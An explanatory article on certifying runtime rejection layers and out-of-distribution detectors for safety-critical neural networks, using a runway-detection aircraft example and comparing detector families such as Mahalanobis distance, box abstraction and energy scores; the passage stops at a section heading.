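# Certifying novelty detection and out-of-distribution rejection for safety-critical neural networks

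## What is a rejection layer, and what does certifying one involve?

A rejection layer checks a neural network's inputs or outputs while the system runs, and withholds the network's answer when the check fails. Engineers propose adding such layers to machines whose mistakes can injure people, such as self-driving cars, surgical robots and aircraft. The network whose errors the layer should catch is called the main model. The layer consists of a detector that scores each case, a threshold on that score, and a switch to a fallback. The fallback is what the system does after a rejection, such as braking a car, abandoning an aircraft's approach, or handing control to a person. Certifying the layer means convincing an assessor or a public authority, with evidence, that it catches dangerous errors reliably enough for the safety of the whole system to depend on it.

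### One image, from camera to fallback

An aircraft is two nautical miles from the runway on a clear day. A camera photographs the view ahead, a neural network draws a box around the runway in the image, and software calculates the aircraft's position from the box's location. If the box is misplaced, the calculated position will be wrong when the aircraft is close to the ground. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built the runway-finding part of such a system, added three detectors, and ran everything together on stored images.

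Detectors screen the image before it reaches the main model. The first uses six numbers from other sensors, not the image itself: the distance to the runway, two angles that fix the flight path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Each number has a permitted range (roll must stay within ten degrees either way, for example), and together the ranges describe a cone of normal approaches. This aircraft is inside the cone, so the image passes. The second detector computes four simple properties of the image, including brightness, and compares each with its range in the training images. All four are within range.

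The main model, a small network from the YOLO family of object-finding models, processes the image only at this point and returns a box with a confidence score. The third detector reads values from inside the network, just before its output, and compares them with the values that accompanied correct boxes in training. If they fit, the box goes on to the position software; otherwise, the software receives no box and the fallback takes over. The chain ended at the rejection in the experiment, but in an aircraft it would continue, perhaps with the pilot taking control or with a go-around, in which the aircraft stops descending and climbs away to try again.

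A detector can make two kinds of error. In a miss, it accepts a case it should have rejected and lets the bad box through. In a false rejection, it rejects a case the main model would have handled correctly, and the aircraft abandons a good approach unnecessarily. A stricter threshold reduces misses but increases false rejections, so neither rate is very informative alone.

### Channels, demands and integrity levels

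The terms for this arrangement come from safety engineering and predate neural networks. A safe state is a condition in which the hazard can no longer cause harm, and a channel is a part of a system that can bring the system to a safe state by itself. A demand is an occasion when a safety function is needed. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2022) introduces its general safety standard with an example in which a valve must open within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel rises to 2.6 bar. The rise in pressure is the demand. For the rejection layer on the aircraft, a demand arises when the main model returns a box so wrong that it endangers the landing.

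A rejection layer's probability of failure on demand (pfd) is the chance that it fails on a randomly chosen demand. The layer can fail because the detector misses the error, or because the switch or the fallback fails after the error is detected. If *c* is the detection coverage, meaning the share of dangerous cases that the layer catches, and *s* is the chance that the aircraft then reaches a safe state, the pfd is 1 − *cs*. Even a perfect fallback cannot bring the pfd below 1 − *c*.

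That floor matters because the standard grades safety functions in four safety integrity levels (SIL). A SIL 1 function makes the harmful event between 10 and 100 times rarer, and each further level multiplies the reduction by ten, up to a factor of 100,000 at the top of SIL 4. For a function that acts only on occasional demands, the factor is the reciprocal of the pfd, so SIL 1 needs a pfd below 0.1, or detection coverage above 90%, and SIL 2 needs coverage above 99%. The three runway detectors together caught about half of the network's errors. That figure gives a rough idea of the improvement needed, but it is not a pfd, because it counts single images and one bad box in a long sequence need not endanger a landing. IEC assigns the level to the whole safety function, from the sensor to the final action, so a detector cannot have a SIL of its own.

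### Why a wrong box is a design failure

Engineers distinguish random hardware failures from systematic failures. A random hardware failure occurs when a part degrades and gives out at an unpredictable time, such as a relay that sticks. A systematic failure comes from the equipment's specification, design or use. Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2014), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a failure that follows deterministically from its cause and that only a change to the design, manufacturing process or procedures can eliminate. According to a second entry, Electropedia's *systematic failure* (2015), anyone can reproduce such a failure by recreating the conditions.

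A network's wrong answers closely fit this description. If a trained network misplaces a box in an image, it will make the same error every time it is given that image, in every aircraft that carries a copy, even though nothing has worn out. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists "some particular combination of inputs" among the triggers of systematic faults, and a camera image is a combination of many pixel values. A second copy of the network therefore offers no protection against these errors, unlike a second relay installed in case the first one sticks.

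The randomness in a pfd for a network or a learned detector comes from which images it encounters, so the figure always describes a mix of situations as well as the software, and it changes when the mix changes. Standards writers have long been wary of such numbers. The introduction to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified", but developers may still claim the target figure if they have met all the standard's requirements. That allowance is based on experience with conventional engineering, and it is unclear how far it applies to a detector that has learned from images what to accept.

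### Three things a detector may look for

The three runway detectors check for different problems. The first checks whether an input falls within the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which the system is designed to work. For the runway network, these are the landing cone, a single runway with distinctive markings and fully in view, and clear daylight without fog or rain. The second detects out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are unlike those drawn from the training distribution. The third detects out-of-model-scope inputs, on which the main model gives an unacceptable output, whether or not the input is novel. A different network would have a different scope, even with the same ODD and training images.

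The three sets do not coincide. If an aircraft banks at eleven degrees on an otherwise ordinary approach, one degree more than the landing cone allows, it breaches the ODD. Yet the image may resemble many in the training set, and the network may still box the runway correctly. This case is realistic. Dario and colleagues found that only 7,868 of the 12,212 synthetic training images in the public dataset they used, about 64%, lay inside the landing cone, and they removed the rest before training. Without this check, the training distribution would have extended well beyond the ODD.

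An image of a cleared runway surrounded by snowy fields under a blue sky meets every stated condition, so it is inside the ODD. If no training image showed snow, the image is still out of distribution, but the network may find the runway anyway because the markings look the same as usual. Rejecting this image would be a false rejection.

The third image shows a centred approach on a summer day, with nothing new in view, but the network draws its box around a parallel taxiway instead of the runway. Neither a check on flying conditions nor a check for novelty gives a reason to reject this image, yet it is the only one of the three that endangers the aircraft. In other cases the sets overlap. Thick fog, for example, is outside the ODD, looks unlike clear-weather training data and may also cause the network to fail.

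In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) sort similar cases by cause, using a traffic-sign reader as their example. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a car built for the European market. A rare European sign, present in only a few training images, falls into a gap in the data. The network may also fail to learn a sign that is common in the data, because the developers tuned training for the best overall score. Each cause needs a different repair, which is a reason to distinguish them. Hodge and colleagues call all of this OOD detection, while Dario and colleagues reserve "OOD" for inputs that are inside the ODD. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers should judge a detector by the wrong predictions it catches, since a network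 can be right about some novel inputs and wrong about some familiar ones.

### Origins

The idea of rejecting doubtful cases is older than deep learning. Chow (1957), working on machines that read characters, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings. Chow (1970) set out the optimal trade-off between errors and rejections, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, trace their field to that year. Suppose that an error carries a penalty of 1, a correct answer carries none and a rejection carries *λ*. Answering with the most probable class, whose probability is *p*, then has an expected penalty of 1 − *p*, so rejection is better whenever *p* is below 1 − *λ*. This threshold is usually called Chow's rule (*Classification with Reject Option*, 2025). The rule assumes that *p* is right, but there is little reason to think so for an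 input unlike anything in the training data. Bishop (1994), in *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, treated such novel inputs as an important source of error in networks that had passed their tests. He proposed a way to measure novelty and examined how it related to the reliability of the output in a network that monitored oil flow in pipelines. Bishop (1995), in *Neural Networks*, wrote that neural networks were commonly considered unsuitable for safety-critical systems.

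### The attraction of the scheme

Many of the reasons for that view still hold. Ferreira and colleagues explain why work done before deployment cannot establish whether a network that interprets images is safe. Because the network learned from examples, engineers have no full specification to test it against and cannot easily trace how it reaches a prediction. There are also too many possible images to cover, and the network can be highly confident in a wrong answer.

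A rejection layer is meant to avoid these problems. The assessor treats the main model as untrustworthy and asks for proof about a smaller, simpler part. This approach has worked for other machines. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not hit people. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and a monitor compares it with the braking distance. The comparison takes one line of arithmetic and guards against bad decisions by the robot's planning software, however complicated that software is.

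The comparison holds only partly for the runway. The check on the landing cone is about as simple as the robot's, and Dario and colleagues think rule-based checks like this can be verified and certified. But it would pass the image with the boxed taxiway, because all six numbers satisfy its rules. To catch that error, a detector needs information about the contents of the image or the inner workings of the network. Detectors that can use such information are usually learned, and so raise the same difficulties of specification and testing as the network. The scheme therefore depends on whether a detector can be simple enough to verify and still have enough information to catch the errors.

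### What an assessor must be convinced of

Developers present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated use. According to Hodge and colleagues, someone must approve the case before deployment, and the developers must keep it valid while the system operates. The argument for a rejection layer has five parts, and a failure in any of them can invalidate it.

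The requirement itself has to be right. A detector that rejects every foggy image may meet its specification and still accept an image of a taxiway that it should reject. Some evidence suggests that such mistakes are common in control systems generally. The IEC cites a study of 34 incidents, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, that attributed 44% of them primarily to the specification. The sample is small and covers conventional equipment, but a learned function is, if anything, harder to specify.

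Developers have to show by measurement that detection is adequate. The assessor will want to know how often the detector misses, which images the developers used to count the misses, and whether those images resemble the conditions the aircraft will meet. A high score on deliberately strange pictures is weak evidence that the detector will work on a taxiway. The evidence should also include the rate of false rejections, because crews who repeatedly see good approaches rejected may come to distrust the layer or switch it off.

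The implementation must be correct, meaning that the software computes the score as designed, compares it with the right threshold and finishes in time. This is the most familiar of the tasks, but it isn't sufficient, because a program without bugs can still apply a badly learned boundary.

Independence from the main model is harder to show. In *System Reliability Theory*, Rausand counts a layer of protection as independent only if its designers can demonstrate that no single cause could make it and another layer they claim fail on the same demand, which is called a common-cause failure. All three runway detectors have some tie to the main model. The second learned its ranges from the same training images, the third reads the network's internal values, and even the first uses limits that also determined which images the network trained on. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a trade-off. A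 detector that shares no information with the main model can be added to any network, but developers typically use it only to detect novelty, and it often rejects less well because it cannot learn from the main model's mistakes. A detector that uses the main model's output can also respond to ambiguous cases, but it is less separate from the model.

Finally, the fallback has to be safe when the layer triggers it. The landing cone runs from 3 nautical miles to 0.08 nautical miles from the runway. At 140 knots, a typical approach speed for an airliner, the aircraft covers the first distance in about 77 seconds and the second in about two. A rejection at three miles gives the crew time to look up, find the runway and decide what to do. At 0.08 miles, a pilot who has been watching the automation can do very little, and an automatic go-around has to begin from just above the ground. A safety function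 could therefore be acceptable at the start of the cone but unacceptable near the end, even with the same detector and the same miss rate.

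## How does a detector decide which inputs to reject?

If higher scores mean less familiar cases, a detector rejects an input *x* when its score *S*(*x*) exceeds the threshold *τ*. Researchers who compare detectors typically set *τ* so that the detector accepts 95% of inputs like those in the training set (Müller and Hein, *Mahalanobis++*, 2025). This fixes the rate of false rejections on familiar inputs, but not the rate at which the detector accepts unfamiliar ones. It would also reject far too many ordinary images for most vehicles. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) gives ten images a second as a realistic rate for a self-driving car. At that rate, a detector that rejects 5% of ordinary images would reject one every two seconds on average.

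Developers can also tune a detector on examples of what it should catch. *Monitizer*, a software tool by Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues (2024), includes 19 published detectors and searches for good settings automatically. A developer might use it to find settings that catch as many blurry images as possible while accepting at least 70% of ordinary ones. The resulting threshold suits blur but may work poorly on other kinds of novelty. Azeem and colleagues note that typically no detector does well on every kind.

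Detectors differ most in the data they use. Some use only other sensors, some use the raw image, and others use the main model's internal values or output. This choice determines where a detector falls in the trade-off that Hendrickx and colleagues describe between having more information and being more separate from the main model.

### Other sensors and stated conditions

The landing-cone check in the runway experiment is a rule check. It needs no training because its limits come from the operational design domain (ODD), which requires, for example, that the approach path slope down by between 2.2 and 3.8 degrees. In flight, a satellite-positioning receiver and inertial sensors could supply the six values it checks. Engineers choose each threshold by reasoning, so an assessor can ask why the roll limit is ten degrees rather than twelve.

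A rule can only cover conditions that an instrument measures. The runway ODD also requires clear daylight, but the dataset had no weather or lighting data, so Dario and colleagues could check only the cone. When they added artificial fog, blur and noise to the images, the position and attitude data stayed the same, so the rule check could not detect the change.

Simple sensors can also make a rule too cautious. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a car whose laser detects obstacles but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from a moving vehicle. The car should stop for the pedestrian and only slow slightly for the vehicle. A rule that stopped the car for every obstacle would make it barely usable.

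### The raw input

The second runway detector computes the brightness, saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edge detail in each image. Dario and colleagues fitted a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to the training values of each property and cut off the extremes, for instance the outermost 1%. The detector rejects an image if any property falls outside the remaining range. If each range excludes 1% of the training images, the four checks together reject between 1% and 4% of them, depending on how many images are extreme in more than one property.

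These checks detect fog or a faulty camera well, but they reduce each image to four summary numbers and lose nearly all of its content. An image of a taxiway in ordinary light passes these checks. An image with an unusual combination of properties, such as low brightness with high saturation, also passes if each value is common by itself.

A density estimate takes combinations of input values into account. The developer estimates *p*(*x*), which measures how densely the training inputs cluster around *x*, and uses −log *p*(*x*) as the score. One way is to centre a small smooth bump on every training example and add the bumps together. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) places Bishop's early monitor in this family and notes that such likelihoods require a lot of computation. The method is practical for a dozen sensor readings, but a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels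 contains 3,072 numbers, and no realistic training set fills a space with that many dimensions.

Density thresholds can also fail in high dimensions. Suppose an input consists of 1,024 independent values, each drawn from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest where all the values are zero, but almost every sample lies about 32 units (the square root of 1,024) from that point. A density threshold would accept the all-zero input even though it resembles none of the examples.

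An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image from the code. Developers train it on the main model's training images and use the reconstruction error, the squared difference between the original and the rebuilt image, as the score. This avoids estimating a density. They expect the autoencoder to rebuild unfamiliar images badly. Ferreira and colleagues consider autoencoders more likely than simple image statistics to detect unfamiliar content. However, training does not prevent the autoencoder from rebuilding some unfamiliar images well, and plain images are easy to rebuild whether or not they are familiar. The autoencoder may also learn features that differ from the main model's, and so rebuild an image accurately even though the main model gets it wrong.

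These detectors score an image independently of the main model, so they cannot identify an ordinary-looking image that a particular model gets wrong.

### The main model's internal features

A neural network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers. The list from a layer near the output is the image's feature vector, *φ*(*x*). Images of the same class tend to have similar feature vectors, so a detector can describe the region that the training vectors occupy and reject any image whose vector falls outside it. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of describing the region: ellipsoids, stored neighbours and boxes.

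**Mahalanobis distance.** Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, assumed that each class forms an ellipsoidal cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. They calculated the mean feature vector *μₖ* of each class *k* and one covariance matrix *C* for all classes, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. Written so that a higher score means a less familiar input, the distance to the nearest class is

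*D*(*x*) = minₖ (*φ*(*x*) − *μₖ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*φ*(*x*) − *μₖ*).

The matrix *C*⁻¹ makes the distance depend on direction. Suppose a class has two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, so that they usually rise and fall together. The vectors (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis scores are 4.2 and 80. If the class's feature vectors follow a Gaussian distribution (bell-shaped in every direction), a threshold of 6.0 accepts 95% of them. With that threshold, the detector accepts (2, 2) and rejects (2, −2). Checking each feature separately would not distinguish the two vectors, because every value is two standard deviations from its mean.

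The Gaussian assumption often fails. Müller and Hein found that in several modern networks the lengths of the feature vectors vary much more than the assumption allows, and that short vectors get low scores whether or not the image is familiar. This explains why the method can accept a plain black image, which activates the network only weakly and so has a feature vector close to zero. With 1,024 features, training vectors have an average score of 1,024 relative to their own class mean, and a vector near zero can easily score less. Müller and Hein rescale every feature vector to length 1 before calculating the means and the covariance, which improved detection across the 44 image classifiers they tested. Azeem and colleagues mention that results for Mahalanobis detectors can also change when the same program moves from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor, so an assessor would want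 tests on the hardware that will be installed.

A **nearest-neighbour** detector stores the training images' feature vectors and scores a new image by the distance from its vector to the closest stored ones, for example to the tenth closest. It assumes no particular shape for the region that the training data occupy, so it can follow an irregular one closely, but it needs a lot of memory. A million training images with 1,024 features each require about a billion stored numbers, which the detector must search for every new image.

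**Box abstraction.** Boxes need much less storage. Henzinger and colleagues build and use them as follows:

1. Run the trained network on its training images, discard the images that it misclassifies, and record the feature vectors of the rest.
2. Within each class, group similar vectors into clusters.
3. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every feature. These pairs of limits define a box.
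4. In operation, take the class that the network predicts. Accept the prediction if the new feature vector lies inside at least one of that class's boxes, and reject it otherwise.

In a worked example with two features, the four training vectors of one class are (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the class's box runs from 0.30 to 0.52 for the first feature and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. If the network predicts this class for a new image with the vector (0.45, 0.50), the detector accepts the prediction because the vector lies inside the box. It rejects the same prediction for (0.02, 0.35) because that vector lies outside the box, even though it lies inside the other class's box.

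The detector accepts every training case used to build the boxes. It also accepts inputs whose features fall in a box's empty corners. The vector (0.30, 0.51) is inside the box although no training image had that combination, and a box around the correlated features in the Mahalanobis example would probably contain both (2, 2) and (2, −2). Clustering reduces this problem by replacing one large box with several small ones. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that the detector misses novel inputs whose features fall inside a box, and suggest running another kind of detector alongside it.

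The original method gives only a yes-or-no result, and developers adjust its strictness by shrinking or enlarging the boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues replaced this result with a graded score. They count how many features lie outside each of the predicted class's boxes and take the lowest count. In the two-feature example, (0.60, 0.50) scores 1 and (0.60, 0.60) scores 2. They also extended the boxes to earlier layers, which apply many small filters across the image. For each filter, they record the lowest and highest response and the share of the image where the filter is active.

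Other detectors summarise the features more coarsely. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, describes a detector that gives each neuron a range of two standard deviations around its mean for the predicted class. It rejects the input if too few neurons are within range. Cheng and colleagues describe a detector that records only whether each neuron is on or off. It stores every on-off pattern from the training data and rejects an input whose pattern differs from all of them in more than a set number of neurons.

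When a detector of this kind rejects an image, it is unclear whether the image is strange or the network misinterpreted an ordinary one. Dario and colleagues therefore classify all such detectors as checks for out-of-model-scope inputs, although the detectors' inventors usually describe them as OOD detectors. If the purpose is to catch errors, this ambiguity does little harm during operation, but it makes a rejection harder to investigate afterwards.

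### Images with several objects

Most of these methods were designed for classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. The runway network is an object detector, which locates objects and draws a box around each. Cheng and colleagues list four errors an object detector can make: it can miss an object, report one that isn't there, mislabel an object, or draw a box of the wrong size.

A detector can check the whole image at once. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues did this for PolyYolo, a network trained on street scenes, in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks* (2022). They could not use a separate range for each class, because one image may contain cars, pedestrians and cyclists together. Instead, they calculated a single range for each neuron from 500 training images, whatever objects were present. The score is the share of neurons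 outside their ranges, and the detector compares it with the scores of 100 further street images. But a distant pedestrian affects only a small fraction of the neurons, so an error about that pedestrian may barely change the score.

The other option is to check each detected object. In the 2026 runway experiment, Dario and colleagues applied box abstraction to a separate feature vector for every box that the network drew, so each rejection applies to a particular object. But if the network fails to find the runway, it produces no vector for it, and the detector has nothing to reject. Dario and colleagues note that researchers have proposed very few techniques for object detection.

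Consistency checks need only the network's output and can sometimes catch a missed object. *Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) compares detections with the labels that occurred in each region of the training images and with the results of tracking software. Such checks can flag a box of implausible size or a car that disappears between one frame and the next, but not a plausible mistake that persists, such as a taxiway that the network labels as a runway in every frame.

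### The main model's output

A classifier's last layer produces one number *zₖ* for each class, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σᵢ exp(*zᵢ*).

The simplest output detector rejects an input when the network's highest class probability, called the maximum softmax probability, is below a threshold. This takes almost no computation, but it can miss unfamiliar inputs because softmax divides all the probability among the known classes, even if the input belongs to none of them. Cheng and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits and then gave it 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of them, the network assigned some digit a probability between 0.95 and 1.

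The energy score, introduced in 2020, keeps information that softmax discards. Its formula is

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σᵢ exp(*zᵢ*/*T*),

where *T* is a constant, often set to 1, and the detector rejects inputs with high energy. Consider one image with logits (10, 5, 5) and another with (5, 0, 0). The differences between the logits are the same, so softmax gives the top class a probability of 0.987 in both cases. The energies are about −10 and −5. If familiar images usually have energies below −8, the detector rejects only the second image. It will still accept a novel image that happens to produce large logits.

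An ensemble consists of several networks trained separately for the same task, and the detector treats disagreement among them as a warning. If two networks each give a score of 0.98 to a different class, the average for either class is at most 0.50, so a threshold above 0.50 rejects the input. Five networks need about five times the computation of one. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network, which it runs several times with some neurons switched off at random. Neither method helps when all the networks or runs give the same wrong answer. Ferreira and colleagues judge that uncertainty estimates with provable accuracy are too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations are either still too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

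### Chow's rule and its weak point

Chow's rule rejects an input when the largest class probability, *p*ₘₐₓ, is below 1 − *λ*, where *λ* is the loss from a rejection and an error has a loss of 1. Below that threshold, the expected loss from answering, 1 − *p*ₘₐₓ, is greater than *λ*. If a misread digit is as bad as 20 rejections, *λ* is 0.05 and the threshold is 0.95. The system should answer when *p*ₘₐₓ is 0.97, because the expected loss from answering is 0.03, and reject when *p*ₘₐₓ is 0.90, because it is 0.10. If the probabilities are right, no other policy has a lower expected loss.

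The same rule accepts the roughly 4,000 clothing pictures whose largest probability is 0.95 or more. All 4,000 answers are wrong, because no item of clothing is a digit, whereas the network's probabilities imply at most 200 errors. Rejecting the other 6,000 pictures brings the total penalty to about 4,300, compared with 500 for rejecting everything.

The rule's arithmetic is sound, but it needs a probability that the network does not supply. At best, softmax gives the probability that the image shows a 7 if it shows a digit at all. If *r* is the probability that the image shows any digit, the chance that the answer is correct is *r* × *p*ₘₐₓ, and the system should reject when this product is below 1 − *λ*. With *p*ₘₐₓ at 0.99 and *r* at 0.5, the product is 0.495, far below the threshold of 0.95. Detectors that read the input or the features provide evidence about *r*, but their scores are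 distances and counts, not probabilities. To convert a Mahalanobis score of 80 into a value of *r*, developers would need to know how often novel inputs occur and what scores they tend to get, which they rarely know before deployment.

### The families compared

Inspecting a detector's logic can mean following each calculation or understanding what the quantities represent. An assessor can do both for the landing cone. With box abstraction, the assessor can verify that a feature lies between 0.30 and 0.52 but usually cannot say what the feature represents or why 0.53 would be dangerous. Dario and colleagues raise a similar objection to safety rules based on neuron values.

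| Family | What it reads | Needs the main model? | Can an assessor inspect its logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks | Other sensors, stated conditions | No | Yes, including the reason for each limit |
| Image-property ranges | Raw image | No | Yes, though the limits come from training data |
| Density estimate | Raw input | No | Formula yes; the fitted density is hard to check in high dimensions |
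| Autoencoder | Raw image | No | No, it is itself a learned network |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features | Yes | Formula yes, meaning of the features no |
| Nearest neighbours | Internal features | Yes | Partly; the closest training images can be viewed |
| Box abstraction | Internal features and predicted class | Yes | Each comparison yes, meaning of the features no |
| Consistency checks | Detected objects, often over several frames | Yes, its output only | Mostly yes |
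| Softmax probability, energy score | Output probabilities or logits | Yes, its output only | Comparison yes, origin of the numbers no |
| Ensembles | Outputs of several networks | Yes, plus further networks | Comparison yes, the networks no |

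## What should the rejection layer be required to detect?

The rejection layer could be required to reject every input unlike the training data, or every input on which the main model is wrong. If the training data contains no snowy runways, rejecting an image of one that the network would have found is correct under the first requirement but a false alarm under the second. The reverse is true of rejecting an ordinary image in which the network mistook a taxiway for a runway.

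### The case for rejecting novelty

Test results support claims only about inputs like those tested. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) says that a network can reasonably be expected to do well close to its training data but may fail where no training example lies nearby. On this view, a correct answer to a novel input should not count in the network's favor, because nobody had grounds to expect it.

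The novelty requirement is also convenient because developers can fit a detector to the training data without collecting failures, and can keep the same requirement when they replace the main model, since it is not defined in terms of that model.

An assessor cannot test a requirement to reject out-of-distribution inputs until someone chooses where the distribution ends, and the result then depends on that choice. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, brightened the test images of a network that labels small photographs. Accuracy fell from 94% on the originals to 80%, 55% and 38% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. It is unclear at which factor the images stop belonging to the training distribution, and a detector that rejected every image at factor 2 would discard four correct answers for every error. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled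 Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) also notes that machine learning has no settled definition of "out-of-distribution".

### The case for rejecting errors

Guérin and colleagues argue that developers should judge a detector by whether it catches the main model's errors. The correct decision is then clear for every labelled test image, because the detector should accept the model's answer if it is right and reject it if it is wrong. They regard novelty detection as a proxy for this task and ran experiments to test how good a proxy it is.

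They used networks trained on three image collections. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers. They paired each collection with nine sets of unfamiliar images. Three sets showed classes the network had never seen, three contained images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to cause errors. With two network designs, this made 54 scenarios.

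A simulated perfect novelty detector rejected every image from the unfamiliar set and accepted every image from the familiar one. Such a detector should do best on unseen classes, where the network cannot be right. Even there, its median detection coverage across 18 scenarios was below 93%, so in at least half of them it missed more than 7% of the network's errors. Coverage was even lower for altered images and attacks, and in those scenarios the detector also rejected many correct answers.

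All the missed errors were on familiar images, so the share of errors missed depends on the proportion of images that are novel. Suppose a network is right on 93% of familiar images and wrong on every novel one. In a test with 10,000 of each, a perfect novelty detector catches 10,000 of 10,700 errors, or 93%. If only one image in 100 is novel, 10,000 images produce 100 errors on novel images and 693 on familiar ones, and the same detector catches 13%. Novel scenes are probably much rarer for vehicles in use than in these tests, in which case the detector would miss more than 7% of errors.

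The second experiment compared six real detectors: Mahalanobis distance, box abstraction, maximum softmax probability, the energy score, and versions of the last two that clip unusually large values inside the network. Guérin and colleagues compared every pair across the 54 scenarios with a paired statistical test. Box abstraction clearly had the highest coverage when they counted errors caught, but not when they counted novel inputs caught. The benefit of clipping was also clearest in the error results. A developer who chose from a novelty ranking could therefore pass over the detector that catches the most errors. However, box abstraction may have caught more errors partly by rejecting more inputs overall, since Guérin and colleagues call it the most conservative of the six.

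The choice of target also affects how developers should build the detector. A novelty detector should learn from all the training images, but an error detector should not learn to accept those the network misclassifies. Such images can be rare (one network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images), but leaving them out raised the average coverage of a simple box detector from 75% to 77%. About 68% of the detector's rejections were justified whether or not they were included.

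### Errors that nobody can collect in advance

Defenders of the novelty target can reply that a labelled test set contains only the kinds of error that somebody foresaw. A safety layer matters most when something unforeseen happens, and nobody can sample the resulting errors beforehand.

In *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?*, Dang, Delmas and colleagues (2024) tested how much it helps to know the coming threat when setting the rejection threshold. They exposed 24 combinations of image collection, network and detector to nine threats like those above. They set the thresholds using familiar images alone, or familiar images plus examples of the coming threat, the other eight threats, or all nine. Thresholds tuned on familiar images and only the coming threat worked best. Adding examples of the other eight threats gave results no better than familiar images alone on one measure of balance between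 misses and false rejections, and worse results on another. Dang and colleagues point out that developers who had examples of the real threat would normally put them into the main model's training set.

This supports the reply only in part. It shows that error counts from a test set may not carry over to unexpected inputs. But the detectors that lost performance included Mahalanobis distance and box abstraction, which were designed to detect novelty, so making novelty the target does not avoid the problem. Dang and colleagues still judge detectors by errors.

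*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* avoids the dispute by monitoring the hazard itself, such as a vehicle's approach to an obstacle, without assuming a particular distribution of states. The method assumes error-free knowledge of where the vehicle and the obstacles are, which the main model is supposed to provide in a camera-based system.

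A more practical compromise is to use different targets inside and outside the ODD. Inside it, the layer should reject inputs the network gets wrong, since developers can collect representative inputs and count errors. They can't do this outside the ODD, so there the layer should reject every input, even if the network is right. Dario and colleagues, whose three runway detectors are split in a similar way, insist that any detector that uses the main model's internal values or output be judged on whether the model was correct.

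### Four requirements and two containments

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, propose four safety requirements that combine a limit on the ODD with a limit on the network:

1. Every input that the detector accepts lies inside the ODD.
2. If the system reports that it is uncertain, its output counts as correct.
3. When the network is certain, its error rate is below a set limit *ε*.
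4. The detector rejects every input about which the network is uncertain.

Requirements 2 and 3 keep the whole system's error rate below *ε*, because uncertain outputs count as correct and outputs marked certain include few enough errors. Counting uncertain outputs this way makes sense only if the fallback is safe.

Requirements 1 and 4 apply to the detector. Let *A* be the set of inputs that it accepts, *O* the set inside the ODD and *C* the set on which the network is certain. The requirements are then

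*A* ⊆ *O* and *A* ⊆ *C*.

Neither statement relates *O* to *C*. The network may be certain about some snowy scenes outside the ODD and uncertain about some clear ones inside it, so developers can check the two containments separately. To look for violations of the first, they need images from outside the ODD and a record of which ones the detector accepted, but not the network's answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest collecting such images while the cameras serve only as driver assistance, since owners will then drive in all kinds of conditions. To look for violations of the second, developers need to know when the network is uncertain, but not whether the scene is inside the ODD. Because networks can be overconfident, Cheng and colleagues would test for uncertainty by adding small random changes to each image and seeing whether the prediction stays the same, rather than relying on the network's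 own confidence.

The containments limit what the detector may accept, but a detector that rejects everything satisfies both, so the specification also needs a minimum acceptance rate. They also don't require the detector to catch confident errors. The taxiway image is inside the ODD, and if the network draws the same wrong box after each small change, it counts as certain. Only requirement 3 covers that image, and it makes the network responsible for handling it, even though the rejection layer was meant to guard the network.

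Even when both containments hold, the error rate among accepted inputs can also be higher than the error rate among inputs the network is certain about. If the network is certain about 10,000 inputs and wrong on ten of them, its error rate is 0.1%. If the detector accepts only 1,000 of those inputs, including all ten errors, both containments hold but the error rate among accepted inputs is 1%. Cheng and colleagues mention a more direct test, which is to show that the network's error rate on accepted inputs is below *ε*.

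### From a hazard to a miss rate

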